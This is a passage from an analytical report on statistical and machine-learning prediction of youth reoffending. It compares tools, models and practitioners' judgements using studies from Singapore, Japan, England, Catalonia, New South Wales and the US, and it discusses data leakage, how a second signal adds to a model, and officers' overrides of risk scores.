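Growing more trees shrinks only the second term. Using a random handful of inputs lowers ρ, because it stops every tree from starting with the same strong predictor. Among adults, that predictor is often the criminal record. *Predicting general criminal recidivism in mentally disordered offenders using a random forest approach* (Pflueger, Franke and colleagues, 2015) lists the number of prior convictions first among the important factors for 259 mentally ill offenders, followed by age. Few young probationers in Singapore have a prior criminal record, so a forest there has to rely on many weaker predictors.

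On the test cases, the Singapore forest was right about 65% of the time and had an AUC of 0.69, which the team found was better than existing models built on totals with conventional statistics. In *Impact of Childhood Maltreatment on Recidivism in Youth Offenders*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2015) followed 3,744 young offenders in Singapore, probably the same group, and found that 39% reoffended over an average of 4.8 years. At that rate, someone who predicted that nobody would reoffend would be right 61% of the time, only about four percentage points less often than the forest.

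The AUC is the better guide, and with about 1,500 test cases its margin of error is roughly ±0.03. A share of votes isn't necessarily a calibrated probability, so the agency would have to check calibration separately before an officer treats Ryan's 45% as a literal probability.

Both figures measure the forest by itself. They leave open what officers would have predicted for the same 1,500 young people.

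### How much a learned model adds to a count

The obvious comparison is the eight-item screening version of the YLS/CMI, which Chu and colleagues tested on their 3,264 young probationers from 2004 to 2008. The total score had an AUC of 0.64 for general reoffending and 0.61 for violent reoffending, and it predicted about as well over five years as over one. Youths in the high band (six to eight points) reoffended at about five times the rate of those in the low band (zero to two).

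It worked less well for girls. Its AUC for them was 0.59 over the whole follow-up, and the three bands did not reliably separate girls who reoffended sooner from those who reoffended later or never. The sample included only 313 girls, which may be part of the reason.

In the same study, only four of the eight items clearly predicted general reoffending after the researchers controlled for the others: past conduct problems, trouble at school or work, poor use of leisure time, and family circumstances. Having some criminal friends, which was true of nearly everyone, did not improve the prediction. Yet it adds one point to a youth's score, the same as past conduct problems, which were associated with an 83% higher rate of reoffending. A model trained on these cases might improve on this scoring by giving the friends item almost no weight and the conduct item a lot.

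Comparing the forest's AUC of 0.69 with the count's 0.64 is slightly unfair, because the forest also had administrative data and probably a longer list of items. The full 42-item YLS/CMI would be a better comparison, but it might not do much better than the count. Chu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 11 studies in which YLS instruments also had an average AUC of 0.64.

A Japanese study avoids this problem by testing the assessment tool and the models on the same population. Mori, Harada and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Value of Machine Learning Approach to Improving Predictive Performance*, used follow-up data on 5,942 young people in Japan's juvenile assessment centres, where staff use the Ministry of Justice Case Assessment Tool. The tool had an AUC of 0.67, and three of the six machine-learning methods did significantly better. Gradient boosting had the highest AUC, 0.75. It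 builds decision trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones.

The paper's title understates this result. Mori and colleagues call the gain limited compared with what AI has done in other fields, but they conclude that machine learning is worth using for risk assessment. By the convention used in the Singapore study, the gain raises the prediction's effect size from moderate to large.

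The table below uses the method from the earlier worked example to convert these AUCs into errors for 1,000 young people, of whom 380 will reoffend. The reoffending rate in Japan may well have been different, so the Japanese rows illustrate the size of the gain and don't describe actual Japanese cases.

| | AUC | Reoffenders flagged (of 380) | Non-reoffenders flagged (of 620) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, eight-item count | 0.64 | 228 | 248 |
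| Singapore, random forest | 0.69 | 242 | 225 |
| Japan, existing tool | 0.67 | 236 | 234 |
| Japan, gradient boosting | 0.75 | 260 | 196 |

For every 1,000 young people, the forest would identify 14 more reoffenders than the count and wrongly flag 23 fewer of the others. In Japan, the corresponding figures would be 24 and 38. These gains are worth having if officers are recording the items anyway. But the scores are still far from safe to use on their own, because even the best model in the table flags nearly a third of the young people who would not have reoffended.

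The choice of algorithm probably matters less than whether the weights are learned from data at all. Researchers in the United States compared regressions, neural networks, random forests and other methods on 258,464 youth assessments from several states. Among the best performers, the type of algorithm made little difference once there were more than 5,000 cases. An agency with that many cases could try the more readable methods first and keep one if it is among the best. The Singapore forest was trained on fewer than 2,500 cases, so the choice may still matter for an agency with that few.

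### An AUC of 0.85 in England

Suh, Saunders and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting criminal offence in adolescents who exhibit antisocial behaviour*, reported a much higher figure. Their 679 participants, aged 11 to 17, came from a trial of multisystemic therapy, in which therapists work intensively with the whole family at home. All had shown moderate to severe antisocial behaviour, but many had no recent police record. Over the next 18 months, 43% had a new offence recorded. Using 20 facts that services usually have, such as age, household income and recent offences, gradient boosting reached an average AUC of 0.85 over 100 random splits of the data. Logistic regression reached 0.82.

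A very crude rule reached an AUC of 0.81 by predicting that everyone with a recorded offence in the year before the study would offend again and that nobody else would. It did so well because none of the young people in this dataset without such a record offended during the follow-up. Much of the model's AUC therefore comes from distinguishing young people with a record from those without one. Probation officers never have to make this distinction, because everyone they assess has just offended.

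It is possible to estimate how the model would do on her cases. About 61.5% of the young people who stayed out of trouble had no earlier record. If the model ranked all of them below every reoffender, then

0.853 = 0.615 × 1 + 0.385 × A,

where A is the model's AUC among those who already had a record. This gives A ≈ 0.62, no better than the eight-item count in Singapore. If the model misplaced some of the youths without a record, A would be a little higher. The error rates that Suh and colleagues report suggest the same modest benefit. At the cut-off they used, the model classified about 77% of the young people correctly and the crude rule about 78%.

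The police-record variable also looks odd. Used alone, the number of offences in the previous year had an AUC of just 0.67. By the study's definitions, having no record means having no offences in that year, so ranking by the number should have given about 0.8 as well. The gap might come from missing data that the researchers filled in. Or the yes-or-no variable might have included some offences from after the study began, which would make every model that used it look better than it is. Someone with access to the data should check whether either explanation is right.

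Adding more information about the young people hardly helped. When the researchers added measures of parenting, mental health and family functioning, bringing the number of inputs to 65, the random forest improved slightly and gradient boosting fell from 0.853 to 0.848. In the boosting model with fewer inputs, the third most important input was the trial site, which would be meaningless in another country. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the model on independent data.

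Predicting offences by children without a record is a separate task, and the one critics of net-widening have most reason to fear. Kim and Cheng (2025) modelled it for New South Wales in *Predicting first criminal justice contact before age 18 using a large linked administrative dataset*. They warn that using such models in practice risks misclassification and stigma.

### Why accuracy above 95% in Hunan needs scrutiny

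Zhou, Witt and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Reoffending Using the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth (SAVRY)*, had two trained psychiatrists use files and interviews to rate 246 boys on the SAVRY at a youth detention centre in Changsha, China. Over five years, police rearrested 63 of the boys for violence. The SAVRY total had an AUC of 0.68. Another team later trained several machine-learning models on the same public dataset and reported accuracy above 95% on the test cases.

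That would be an extraordinary improvement from the same 30 ratings. It is even harder to believe because Zhou and colleagues used local police records, so a boy who moved away and offended elsewhere could count as a non-reoffender. Ratings from 2008 could not be used to predict such errors.

The sample is also very small. If a fifth of the boys form the test set, it has 49 boys, about 13 of whom reoffended, so classifying two or three boys differently changes the result noticeably. Predicting no violence for anyone would be right 74% of the time.

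The likeliest culprit is leakage, which means that information about the test cases gets into training. Only a quarter of the boys reoffended, so the later team balanced the data by adding artificial reoffenders. A common technique, SMOTE, takes a real reoffender a and a similar one b and creates a new case somewhere between them:

new case = a + u(b − a),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. This is harmless if a developer sets the test cases aside first. If the developer creates the artificial cases first and splits the data afterwards, a real boy can land in the test set while near-copies of him sit in the training set. The model then only has to recognise him.

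Circo (2024), in *Don't Evaluate Your Model On a SMOTE Dataset*, suspected that this had happened and reran the analysis on the public data. With a normal split, a random forest had an AUC of 0.72 and a logistic regression 0.75, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few test cases. When Circo created the artificial cases before splitting, the forest's AUC rose to 0.98. When he added them only to the training data, it was 0.73. The mistake is therefore enough to produce a result like the other team's, though this doesn't prove that they made it. Until someone tests the model on boys from another centre, or at least on untouched cases, the best estimate for Hunan is an AUC in the low 0.70s.

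Weak testing is common outside Hunan too. Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for violence prediction*, reviewed 38 studies with 40 models, most of them for adults. They judged 31 studies to be at high risk of bias. Only three studies tested a model on outside data, and only eight reported calibration.

The review also counts how many violent people each model's training data included per input, because a model with too few will fit the quirks of its sample. The guideline is at least 20 for methods like random forests. Half of the models had fewer than ten, and the Hunan data include about two for each SAVRY item. Studies with small samples still appear. *Predicting Juvenile Crime Severity Using Machine Learning* (2026) uses data on 102 young offenders in Malaysian rehabilitation schools, again with SMOTE. It classifies how serious their offences were, which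 does not help predict whether they will reoffend.

### Models against people

Neither the Japanese nor the English study compared its models with practitioners' own predictions. There is indirect evidence for Singapore. Chu and colleagues compared the SAVRY with the YLS/CMI and found that the SAVRY's overall rating, which a rater reaches by judgement, predicted both violent and general reoffending, but they concluded that the SAVRY might be no better than the YLS/CMI. If structured judgement predicts about as well as a count, and a learned model predicts slightly better than a count, then the model should predict slightly better than structured judgement. However, this inference combines results from different samples, and differences between them could easily account for a gap of 0.05.

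Experiments by Lin and colleagues, which used adult cases, help show when people predict less accurately than statistical tools. Their 645 online participants made 32,250 predictions. In one dataset, where 11% of defendants were rearrested for a violent crime, the commercial risk tool COMPAS and the researchers' own regression were each right 89% of the time. Participants who were told after each prediction whether it was correct reached 83%. Those who got no feedback reached only 60%, because they kept overestimating the risk even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the base rate.

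Predicting that nobody would be rearrested matches the algorithms' 89% accuracy. The participants were less accurate because they expected too much violence, and officers may also overestimate it. Lin and colleagues suggest recording judges' risk estimates and later showing them the outcomes. A probation service could do the same for its officers without buying a model. The researchers expect this feedback to reduce overprediction but think it would be harder to improve how well people rank cases by risk.

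Participants who saw only age, sex and number of past arrests generally ranked cases about as well as a regression given the same facts. Others saw descriptions covering ten areas, including work, drinking and friends. These extra facts improved the regression's rankings but hardly improved the participants'. In one group of probationers, the half that these better-informed participants considered riskiest contained 58% of those who later returned to prison, compared with the 50% expected from picking at random. The figure was 74% for the adult counterpart of the YLS/CMI and 80% for the regression. In a second group, the figures were closer together, at 57%, 62% and 66%.

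An officer's file is much closer to the fuller description than to the three facts, which counts in favour of a model. But the participants were untrained, were paid a few dollars and never met anyone they assessed. The experiments give good reason to expect an officer to use a thick file inefficiently, but they did not measure how far training and an interview make up for this.

### Written notes and language models

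The models so far have used ratings and administrative records. Officers record much of what they know in written notes, which large language models can now read. A language model could predict reoffending directly from a case description, or it could turn the notes into measurements that a conventional model then uses.

Mallari and colleagues found that language models asked to predict recidivism directly generally did worse than the alternatives, and that instructing them to avoid bias could have unintended effects (cited in Zhang and Coston, 2026, *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*). Language models are improving quickly, so these findings may not hold for the newest ones.

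The second approach looks more promising. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) describes low-security correctional facilities that hold little useful data about their residents. In these facilities, measurements that a language model extracted from residents' written exchanges predicted recidivism well. Those texts were not officers' notes, and the study isn't specific to young people. For Ryan, the equivalent would be a model that finds the mention of the trusted aunt in an interview record and adds it as an input to the prediction.

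More data and better software may improve predictions only up to a point. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) covers a wide range of outcomes for young people and their families. The models' measured performance was about zero for several relevant ones, including whether a youth stole outside the home or took part in a group fight. Reoffending among known offenders may be easier to predict than such behaviour in a general survey, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more detailed file will produce an accurate score.

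Zhang and Coston's own experiments tested language models in a different role, writing the code for a predictive model. They gave 11 language models tasks from child welfare, healthcare and employment in which past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes. In child welfare, a screening worker needs to know the risk to a child if the agency does not step in. Zhang and Coston write this as E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention for a child with features X. A model trained on all past cases instead estimates E[Y | X], which, like Ryan's 45%, averages over whatever the agency did. Children whom services protected then look as if they would have been safe without help.

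When the instructions didn't mention the problem, none of the six earlier language models wrote code that addressed it in the child-welfare task. Five newer models did in 23% of their answers. Some answers described the problem correctly but didn't address it in the code. When the researchers specified the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, the success rate rose to at least 99%.

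To estimate Ryan's risk under supervised probation, a developer can train the model only on youths who received it. This works if, among youths with the same recorded features, the choice of order was unrelated to how they would have fared under supervised probation. If officers sent the more worrying boys to intensive probation because of something they saw in an interview, the model would underestimate the risk under supervised probation. Testing the model on held-out cases, as the Singapore team did, cannot reveal this error, because the officers' choices shaped those cases too.

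## Whether combining judgement and model improves prediction

Adding an officer's judgement could improve even a model that predicts slightly better than she does, because she may notice things that are missing from its data. Researchers call the accuracy gained by adding a source of information its incremental validity, and they measure it by comparing a model that includes the source with one that doesn't. Most studies on young offenders found that practitioners' ratings added little, though one from Singapore found that they helped.

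### Adding practitioners' ratings to a model in Catalonia

Tolan, Miron and colleagues (2019), in *Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness*, fed practitioners' overall judgements into machine-learning models. Their data covered 4,753 young people who finished a sentence in Catalonia's youth justice system in 2010, for offences committed between the ages of 12 and 17. The comparison uses only the 855 whom practitioners had assessed on the SAVRY towards the end of their sentence. Of these, 321 (38%) had reoffended by the end of 2015.

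The researchers trained seven kinds of model on background facts alone, on the SAVRY alone, and on both. The background facts included sex, nationality, age at the offence, earlier offences and details of the sentence. The SAVRY data included the practitioner's overall rating as well as the items and their totals. To test the models on unseen cases, they divided the sample into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, rotating until every part had served as the test. They repeated this process with 50 random starting points.

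| Basis for the prediction | AUC |
|---|---|
| Sum of the 24 SAVRY risk items | 0.64 |
| Practitioner's overall rating | 0.66 |
| Model trained on all the SAVRY data | 0.66 |
| Model trained on background facts | 0.70 |
| Model trained on both | 0.71 |

The model figures are for logistic regression, which gives each input a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability. No other method did better on any of the three sets of inputs. Adding the SAVRY data left a neural network's AUC at 0.70 and raised a random forest's from 0.66 to 0.69, which was still below that of logistic regression without the SAVRY. With 855 cases, each AUC has a margin of error of about ±0.04, so a gain of 0.01 could easily be due to chance.

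The practitioner's overall rating was the only SAVRY feature with a reliable effect in the combined logistic model. Other things being equal, a High rating raised the predicted probability of reoffending by 29 percentage points compared with a Low one. The items and totals had no reliable effects partly because the totals are sums of the items, and a regression that contains both can't separate their effects. The AUCs are better evidence of whether the items and totals add anything to the rating. A model with the rating and everything else on the form did no better than the rating alone, so the practitioners had apparently already used whatever information the items contained about reoffending.

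The averages and standard deviations that Tolan and colleagues report imply that about 23% of the young people rated Low reoffended, compared with 40% of those rated Moderate and 63% of those rated High. The AUC of 0.66 slightly understates how well the practitioners could tell who would reoffend, because a three-level rating gives hundreds of young people the same score. If the practitioners' underlying impressions followed bell curves, a finer scale would have given an AUC of about 0.69, almost the same as that of the model trained on background facts.

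Oddly, a rating with a 29-point effect raised the AUC by only 0.01, possibly because the combined model had too many inputs. It included about 40 SAVRY features besides the overall rating, which left fewer than eight reoffenders for each SAVRY input, and many of those inputs probably added only noise. The researchers did not try adding just the overall rating to the background facts, which might have raised the AUC more.

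These figures also may not apply directly to a boy like Ryan. The SAVRY's overall rating concerns violence, but the outcome here was any reoffending, which may have put the practitioners at a disadvantage. Any disadvantage was probably small, because SAVRY totals predicted non-violent as well as violent reoffending when Lawing and colleagues followed 505 young people on probation for 12 months. The 855 young people were also, on average, at higher risk of violence than the rest of the 4,753. Finally, the researchers counted rearrests, which depend on policing as well as behaviour.

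A bigger problem is that the practitioners and the model both had information that is unavailable before sentencing. The practitioners made their assessments as the sentences were ending, so they could take into account how each youth had behaved in the meantime. The model had details such as the length of the sentence and the delay before it began. Its highest-ranked predictor was the year of the main offence. About 52% of those whose main offence dated from 2009 or 2010 reoffended, compared with 29% of those whose main offence dated from 2007 or 2008. Because everyone in the sample finished their sentence in 2010, the year mainly shows how long ago the offence took place. That would be little use in a pre-sentence report on Ryan, whose offences are recent, like those of most boys at that stage. A model used before sentencing would therefore probably have an AUC below 0.70. The model's extra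 accuracy also came with wider gaps in error rates between Spanish and foreign youths.

### How much a second signal can add

A simple calculation shows why adding a practitioner's fairly good rating to a fairly good model can make so little difference. It uses the bell curves of the earlier worked example. The average reoffender is d1 standard deviations above the average non-reoffender on the model's score and d2 above on the practitioner's, and r is the correlation between the two scores within each group. A high r means that the practitioner and the model tend to overestimate the risk for the same non-reoffenders and underestimate it for the same reoffenders.

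What matters is the part of the practitioner's score that the model's score does not already predict. On that part, the two groups' averages differ by d2 − r·d1, and the standard deviation is √(1 − r²). Adding it to the model's own separation gives

d² = d1² + (d2 − r·d1)²/(1 − r²),

which rearranges to

d² = (d1² + d2² − 2·r·d1·d2)/(1 − r²), with AUC = Φ(d/√2).

Statisticians call d the Mahalanobis distance between the two groups. Physiologists use the same measure to combine biological markers without counting overlapping ones twice (*Robust Physiological Metrics From Sparsely Sampled Networks*).

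The Catalan AUCs of 0.70 and 0.66 correspond to d1 ≈ 0.74 and d2 ≈ 0.58. If r is 0.5, the model already accounts for 0.37 of the practitioner's 0.58, which leaves 0.21. Squaring that and dividing by 0.75 gives 0.06, which raises d² from 0.55 to 0.61 and the AUC only from 0.70 to 0.71. The table below shows the results for other values of r and the change in errors for 1,000 young people of whom 375 will reoffend. The cut-off is again midway between the two groups' averages.

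| Correlation r | Combined AUC | Extra reoffenders flagged | Fewer non-reoffenders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 14 | 23 |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.79 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

When the correlation r is about 0.79, r·d1 equals d2 and the practitioner's rating adds nothing, even though it is well above guessing when used alone. A correlation of about 0.5 would reproduce the Catalan result. That figure is plausible because ten of the SAVRY's 24 risk items concern the youth's history, and some of these overlap with the criminal record. But Tolan and colleagues do not report the correlation. The calculation illustrates their result but does not prove its cause, since a model with too many inputs could have produced the same AUCs.

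The same reasoning suggests that, at r = 0.5, the best statistical average gives the model's score about twice the weight of the practitioner's rating. Ryan's model score is 45%, and his officer's Moderate rating corresponds to 30%. With the base rate of 36% from the earlier example, the combined estimate is about 40%, still above his agency's threshold for intensive probation. If the two sources were independent, the officer's rating would get more weight and the estimate would be about 38%.

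An agency can improve the combined prediction by making officers' ratings more accurate or less correlated with the model's. If the correlation is r = 0.5, raising an officer's AUC from 0.66 to 0.69 would lift the combined AUC to 0.72. Lowering r to 0.3 would have the same effect, even with the officer's AUC still at 0.66. It may therefore be worth asking officers to concentrate on what the records leave out, such as how a boy gets on with his mother, rather than on his convictions, which the model already includes.

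### Adding officers' ratings to court records

In New South Wales, officers complete a 47-item Australian version of the YLS/CMI for every young person on a supervised order. BOCSAR, the state's crime statistics bureau, tested whether these ratings improve on predictions from court records the state already holds. The sample was 1,050 young people who began community orders in 2014, and 60% committed a further proven offence within 12 months.

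The number of earlier court matters and police cautions predicted reoffending among non-Indigenous youths but not among Indigenous youths, so the bureau built separate models for the two groups. It used logistic regression throughout. The inputs included age, number of current offences and time in custody from the records, and the score for each domain of the YLS/CMI.

| AUC | Court records | YLS/CMI | Both |
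|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Indigenous youths | 0.740 | 0.727 | 0.767 |
| Indigenous youths | 0.629 | 0.614 | 0.656 |

BOCSAR concluded that adding the YLS/CMI did not significantly improve prediction for either group, because each combined AUC lay within the margin of error around the AUC for court records alone. A paired comparison could have detected a smaller gain, because both AUCs come from the same young people and much of the sampling error affects them equally.

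The same report also gives the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how well a model fits, with a penalty for each extra variable. Lower values are better. When the bureau added the YLS/CMI, the AIC fell from 673 to 646 for non-Indigenous youths and from 615 to 606 for Indigenous youths. The first drop is large by the usual standards. The officers' ratings therefore probably did add new information in this sample, improving the AUC by slightly less than 0.03.

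It is less clear whether the gain would last. The bureau calculated these AUCs on the same cases it had used to select the variables, which makes any model look better than it is. When it checked the combined model on young people who had started orders in 2013, the AUC for non-Indigenous youths was only 0.665, lower than the AUC for court records alone in 2014. For Indigenous youths it rose slightly, to 0.678. An agency could hardly rely on an improvement of 0.03 when the model's AUC varies by 0.10 from one year to another.

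Two of the officers' domain scores, family circumstances and attitudes, stayed in the combined models for both groups. Among non-Indigenous youths, a medium or high score for family problems was associated with twice the odds of reoffending after accounting for the court record. A list of convictions contains nothing about family life, so it makes sense that the officers' judgement added information there.

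The bureau's test matches the hybrid design in which officers rate the items and a formula combines them. It did not include the officers' overall view of each case. The bureau considers the ratings crucial for choosing an intervention, whatever they add to the prediction, but suggests that agencies treat prediction and needs assessment as separate tasks.

### Adding an overall judgement to a count

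*Risk-Needs Assessment in Juvenile Justice* (Vincent, Chapman and Cook, 2011) tested the overall judgement. Staff in juvenile detention assessed 480 young men on the SAVRY, and the researchers followed them for five years. The young men whom staff judged moderate or high risk were more likely to be rearrested, but adding this judgement to the numeric scores did not improve the prediction.

In Catalonia the items added nothing to the prediction once the overall rating was included, whereas in this study the overall rating added nothing once the numeric scores were included. These results can be reconciled because the same person normally scores the items and then gives the overall rating, so the two contain nearly the same information. Small differences between samples can therefore determine which one predicts better.

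This kind of comparison tests only the last step, in which the practitioner combines 24 item ratings into an overall rating. The interview has already influenced both sides, because staff need it to score the items properly. The result therefore supports Meehl's case for letting a rule combine the practitioner's ratings, but it doesn't show whether her overall rating would improve a model trained on different data.

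Childs and colleagues compared officers' risk ratings with the results of a statistical method for 177 young people on probation in Louisiana. They applied latent class analysis, which groups people with similar profiles, to each youth's totals for historical, individual, social and protective factors. This produced low-, moderate- and high-risk groups without using the officers' overall judgements. The table compares these groups with the officers' ratings on two outcomes: whether probation ended in revocation or another failure, and whether police arrested the youth within six months of release from supervision.

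| AUC | Statistical groups | Officers' violence rating | Officers' non-violent rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure on probation | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| New arrest within six months | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The officers did better on both outcomes, which counts against the general rule that formulas predict better than professionals. However, failure on probation is an unfair test because a high rating can help to bring about the failure it predicts. An officer who considers a boy high-risk may supervise him more closely and catch more breaches, or be quicker to ask for revocation. New arrests after supervision are less affected by this problem, and the officers' advantage in predicting them was small. The officers also gave a High rating for violence to 31% of the young people, while the statistical method put only 18% in its high-risk group. The proportion who failed or were arrested was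 about the same in both high-risk groups, so the officers identified more of the eventual reoffenders but also flagged more young people who stayed out of trouble.

Childs and colleagues did not combine the two methods, but their figures can be used to estimate how accurate the combination would have been. The officers' non-violent rating had a correlation of 0.72 with the statistical groups. For new arrests, the officers' rating had an AUC of 0.62 and the statistical groups had an AUC of 0.57. The formula gives a combined AUC of 0.62, the same as the officers' rating alone. This estimate is approximate because the formula assumes bell-shaped scores and these ratings have only three levels. Still, both methods started from the same officers' item ratings, so neither had much to add to the other.

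### An exception from Singapore

Chu and colleagues found a clearer benefit when the practitioner judged something largely missing from the YLS/CMI count. The Structured Assessment of Protective Factors for Violence Risk, Youth Version (SAPROF-YV) covers factors that make reoffending less likely. The rater scores each factor, then gives a final judgement of how well protected the young person is. Among 822 male youths under community supervision, both the SAPROF-YV total and the final judgement improved the prediction of general reoffending beyond the YLS/CMI's total score and risk rating.

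We would expect this from the formula. The YLS/CMI mostly records problems, so a rating of a boy's strengths should correlate less strongly with its count than a second opinion about his problems would, and could therefore improve the prediction more.

The finding gives practitioners only limited support. The SAPROF-YV's total score improved the prediction, as did the final judgement, so the benefit may come from asking new questions rather than from how practitioners weigh the answers. In that case, an agency could get the same benefit by giving the item scores to a model. With a sample of 822, an improvement can also be statistically reliable but quite small. The comparison was with a simple count, and a learned model such as the Singapore random forest might already get some of the information in the protective factors from its administrative data.

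### Hybrid models for adult defendants

*Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) built several hybrid models for adult defendants and compared them on the same cases. It used earlier research by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who asked online workers with no experience of criminal justice to predict whether 1,000 American defendants would reoffend within two years. Twenty workers judged each defendant from a short description. Tan and colleagues turned the twenty answers into a risk score from 0 to 10 and combined it with the score from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool.

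COMPAS's predictions had an AUC of 0.71 on the test cases, and the crowd's had an AUC of 0.72. A weighted average of the two had an AUC of 0.74. Random forests that also used the defendants' characteristics did slightly worse, at 0.72 to 0.73. The figures varied by about 0.03 depending on which cases were in the test set, so Tan and colleagues describe the improvement as marginal.

The correlation between the two scores was 0.52. With that correlation and AUCs of 0.71 and 0.72, the formula gives a combined AUC of 0.74, the same as the researchers found. This is encouraging for the formula, but it is only one case. It also shows that combining two scores can add little even when they are only moderately correlated.

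For a closer look, the researchers divided defendants into high and low risk on each score and checked who was right.

| | Share of defendants |
|---|---|
| Both right | 49.0% |
| Only COMPAS right | 16.2% |
| Only the crowd right | 15.9% |
| Both wrong | 18.9% |

Someone who always knew whether to believe COMPAS or the crowd could have reached an AUC of 0.85. But when the two disagreed, each was right about half the time, and the researchers found almost nothing in the data to show which one to trust. The best hybrid model for these disputed cases had an AUC of 0.60, with a margin of error that included 0.53. A model that used the crowd's score and the defendants' characteristics without COMPAS did almost as well, at 0.59. Choosing between COMPAS and the crowd could not help with the 19% of defendants whom both got wrong.

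Both scores depended heavily on age and the number of earlier offences. They matched and were correct mostly for people with very long or very short records, who are easy to classify anyway. The disputed cases were much like the others in age and number of earlier offences. Few young probationers in Singapore have earlier offences, so differences between an officer's judgement and a model's prediction would have to come from other factors. This study does not show whether those differences would be more informative.

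Tan and colleagues suggest several reasons for the small gain. Arrest records are an imperfect measure of reoffending, reoffending may be inherently hard to predict, and they had only about 340 disputed cases to learn from. They also point out that the workers lacked expertise and saw only a few facts about each defendant. The lack of information matters most for probation, because the officer has met the young person.

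In another respect, the study's design favoured human judgement, because averaging twenty people's answers cancels out much of their individual inconsistency. A probation service usually has only one officer's rating for each case. That rating contains more random error, so it would probably add less than the crowd's average did unless the officer's extra knowledge made up for it.

The researchers recommend collecting judges' predictions in real cases and recording what additional information the judges used. They expect this information to make hybrid models more useful, but warn that it could also do harm. In some earlier studies, doctors and judges made worse decisions because they acted on information the algorithm lacked.

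## What happens when practitioners override a score

In most studies that compared a tool's risk level with the level an officer set in its place, the officers' changes made predictions less accurate or no more accurate. But when an officer raises a youth's risk level, the youth also gets more supervision, which may prevent the offence the officer expected, so a good override can look like a mistake in the records.

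The youth studies all concern actuarial tools, so they apply to machine-learning scores only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close because in both cases the officer overrides a rule fixed in advance. It is weaker in one respect, because an officer who sees a score of 45% from a random forest may not know whether it already accounts for the fact she has in mind.

### How an override works on the YLS/CMI

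After the count gives a risk level, the officer enters her own estimate further down the form and, if the two differ, writes down why. In the tool's manual, *Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory 2.0*, Hoge and Andrews expect the two levels to agree in most cases. They want officers to override only rarely, because of factors the ratings don't cover, and with "logical argument and reasonable evidence". They also insist that the professional responsible for the youth make the final decision. An officer can therefore override as often as she likes unless her agency adds its own rules.

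Ryan scored 18, which is moderate risk. His officer could lower his rating to low risk because he has an aunt he trusts, a strength that the form records but doesn't take points off for. The officer couldn't properly cite his lack of earlier offences, because the score already reflects it.

Missing information can also justify raising a young person's risk level. The manual allows up to four unscored items, which add nothing to the total. If Ryan's officer could not find out whether he uses drugs, scoring the blank items might have added the two points that would make him high risk.

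### How often officers override, and in which direction

In *Clinical Override Use With the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory*, Schmidt, Killen and colleagues (2024) found that probation officers overrode the tool for 10.8% of 1,259 youths. Overrides were more likely for younger youths with a sexual or violent offence and for youths who scored near the top of the moderate band.

Other agencies override scores far more often. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2023) reports overrides for 32.5% of 597 youths in one metropolitan region of Québec. Practitioners there raised the risk level for about 181 youths and lowered it for about 13. In *Predictive validity of the youth level of service/case management inventory*, Schmidt, Sinclair and Thomasdóttir (2016) found that practitioners raised the risk level for 74.0% of 204 youths who had committed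 sexual offences and 41.6% of 185 who had committed other offences, and lowered it for none.

Override rates also vary widely for the tools that help decide whether to detain a youth before a court hearing. In Nebraska, probation officers can override the detention tool in either direction with a supervisor's approval. *Nebraska Detention Risk Assessment Instrument (RAI) Validation Study* (Hamilton, Hobbs and colleagues, 2025) lists override requests in 2,258 of 5,604 cases, or 40%. A 2016 evaluation put the override rate at 45%. The advocacy group Voices for Children reports that officers in that earlier period almost always overrode towards detention, and that 578 of the 1,191 youths detained had scores that would have allowed their release. The rate was much lower in Sedgwick County, Kansas, where the county's *2021 KDAI Override Report* lists 70 overrides in 830 assessments, or 8% (11%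 excluding cases where detention was mandatory).

Nebraska's officers had some reason to distrust their tool. Practitioners in focus groups doubted that it could identify the high-risk youths who needed detention and were confused about how to score some items. Hamilton and colleagues then found that it predicted missed court dates and new referrals to probation too poorly to meet the usual standards. A high override rate may therefore reflect a poor tool as well as undisciplined officers.

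Officers also raise adults' risk levels. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, which covers 40,539 people assessed with an Ontario tool, reports that 94.1% of overrides raised the level. One likely reason is that officers expect more blame if someone they left at moderate risk commits a serious offence than if they supervise someone too closely, an error that people rarely notice.

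### Counting the same facts twice

The YLS/CMI manual reserves overrides for facts that the ratings don't cover, but officers often seem to act on facts that have already been rated. In Québec, youths with higher scores for criminal history, peer relations, personality and attitudes were more likely to have their risk level raised, although the YLS/CMI already counts all four. *Exceptions to the Rule* (Chappell, Maggard and Higgins, 2013) found that the seriousness of the offence, the prior record, a history of running away or escaping, and age consistently predicted overrides of a youth detention tool. Detention tools commonly score the offence already, as Nebraska's does.

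*Risk Assessment Overrides* covers 259,571 adults on US federal supervision whom officers assessed with a 15-item tool. When officers used their own discretion to override it, the most common reason they gave was substance abuse, in 25% of cases. More than half of all the reasons concerned things the tool already measured.

Counting the same factor twice can change a risk estimate considerably. Suppose a model has already taken Ryan's truancy into account in estimating a 45% chance that he will reoffend, and truancy is 1.5 times as common among youths who reoffend as among similar youths who do not. His odds of reoffending are 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. An officer who adjusts for the truancy again multiplies those odds by 1.5 and gets 1.23, which is a probability of 55%.

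The YLS/CMI is a simple count that weights all its items equally, so an officer who gives extra weight to a strong predictor, such as past conduct problems, might be correcting the tool. A machine-learning model derives its weights from past cases, so an officer who adds weight to a factor it already includes is more likely to make the estimate worse.

### Accuracy before and after the override

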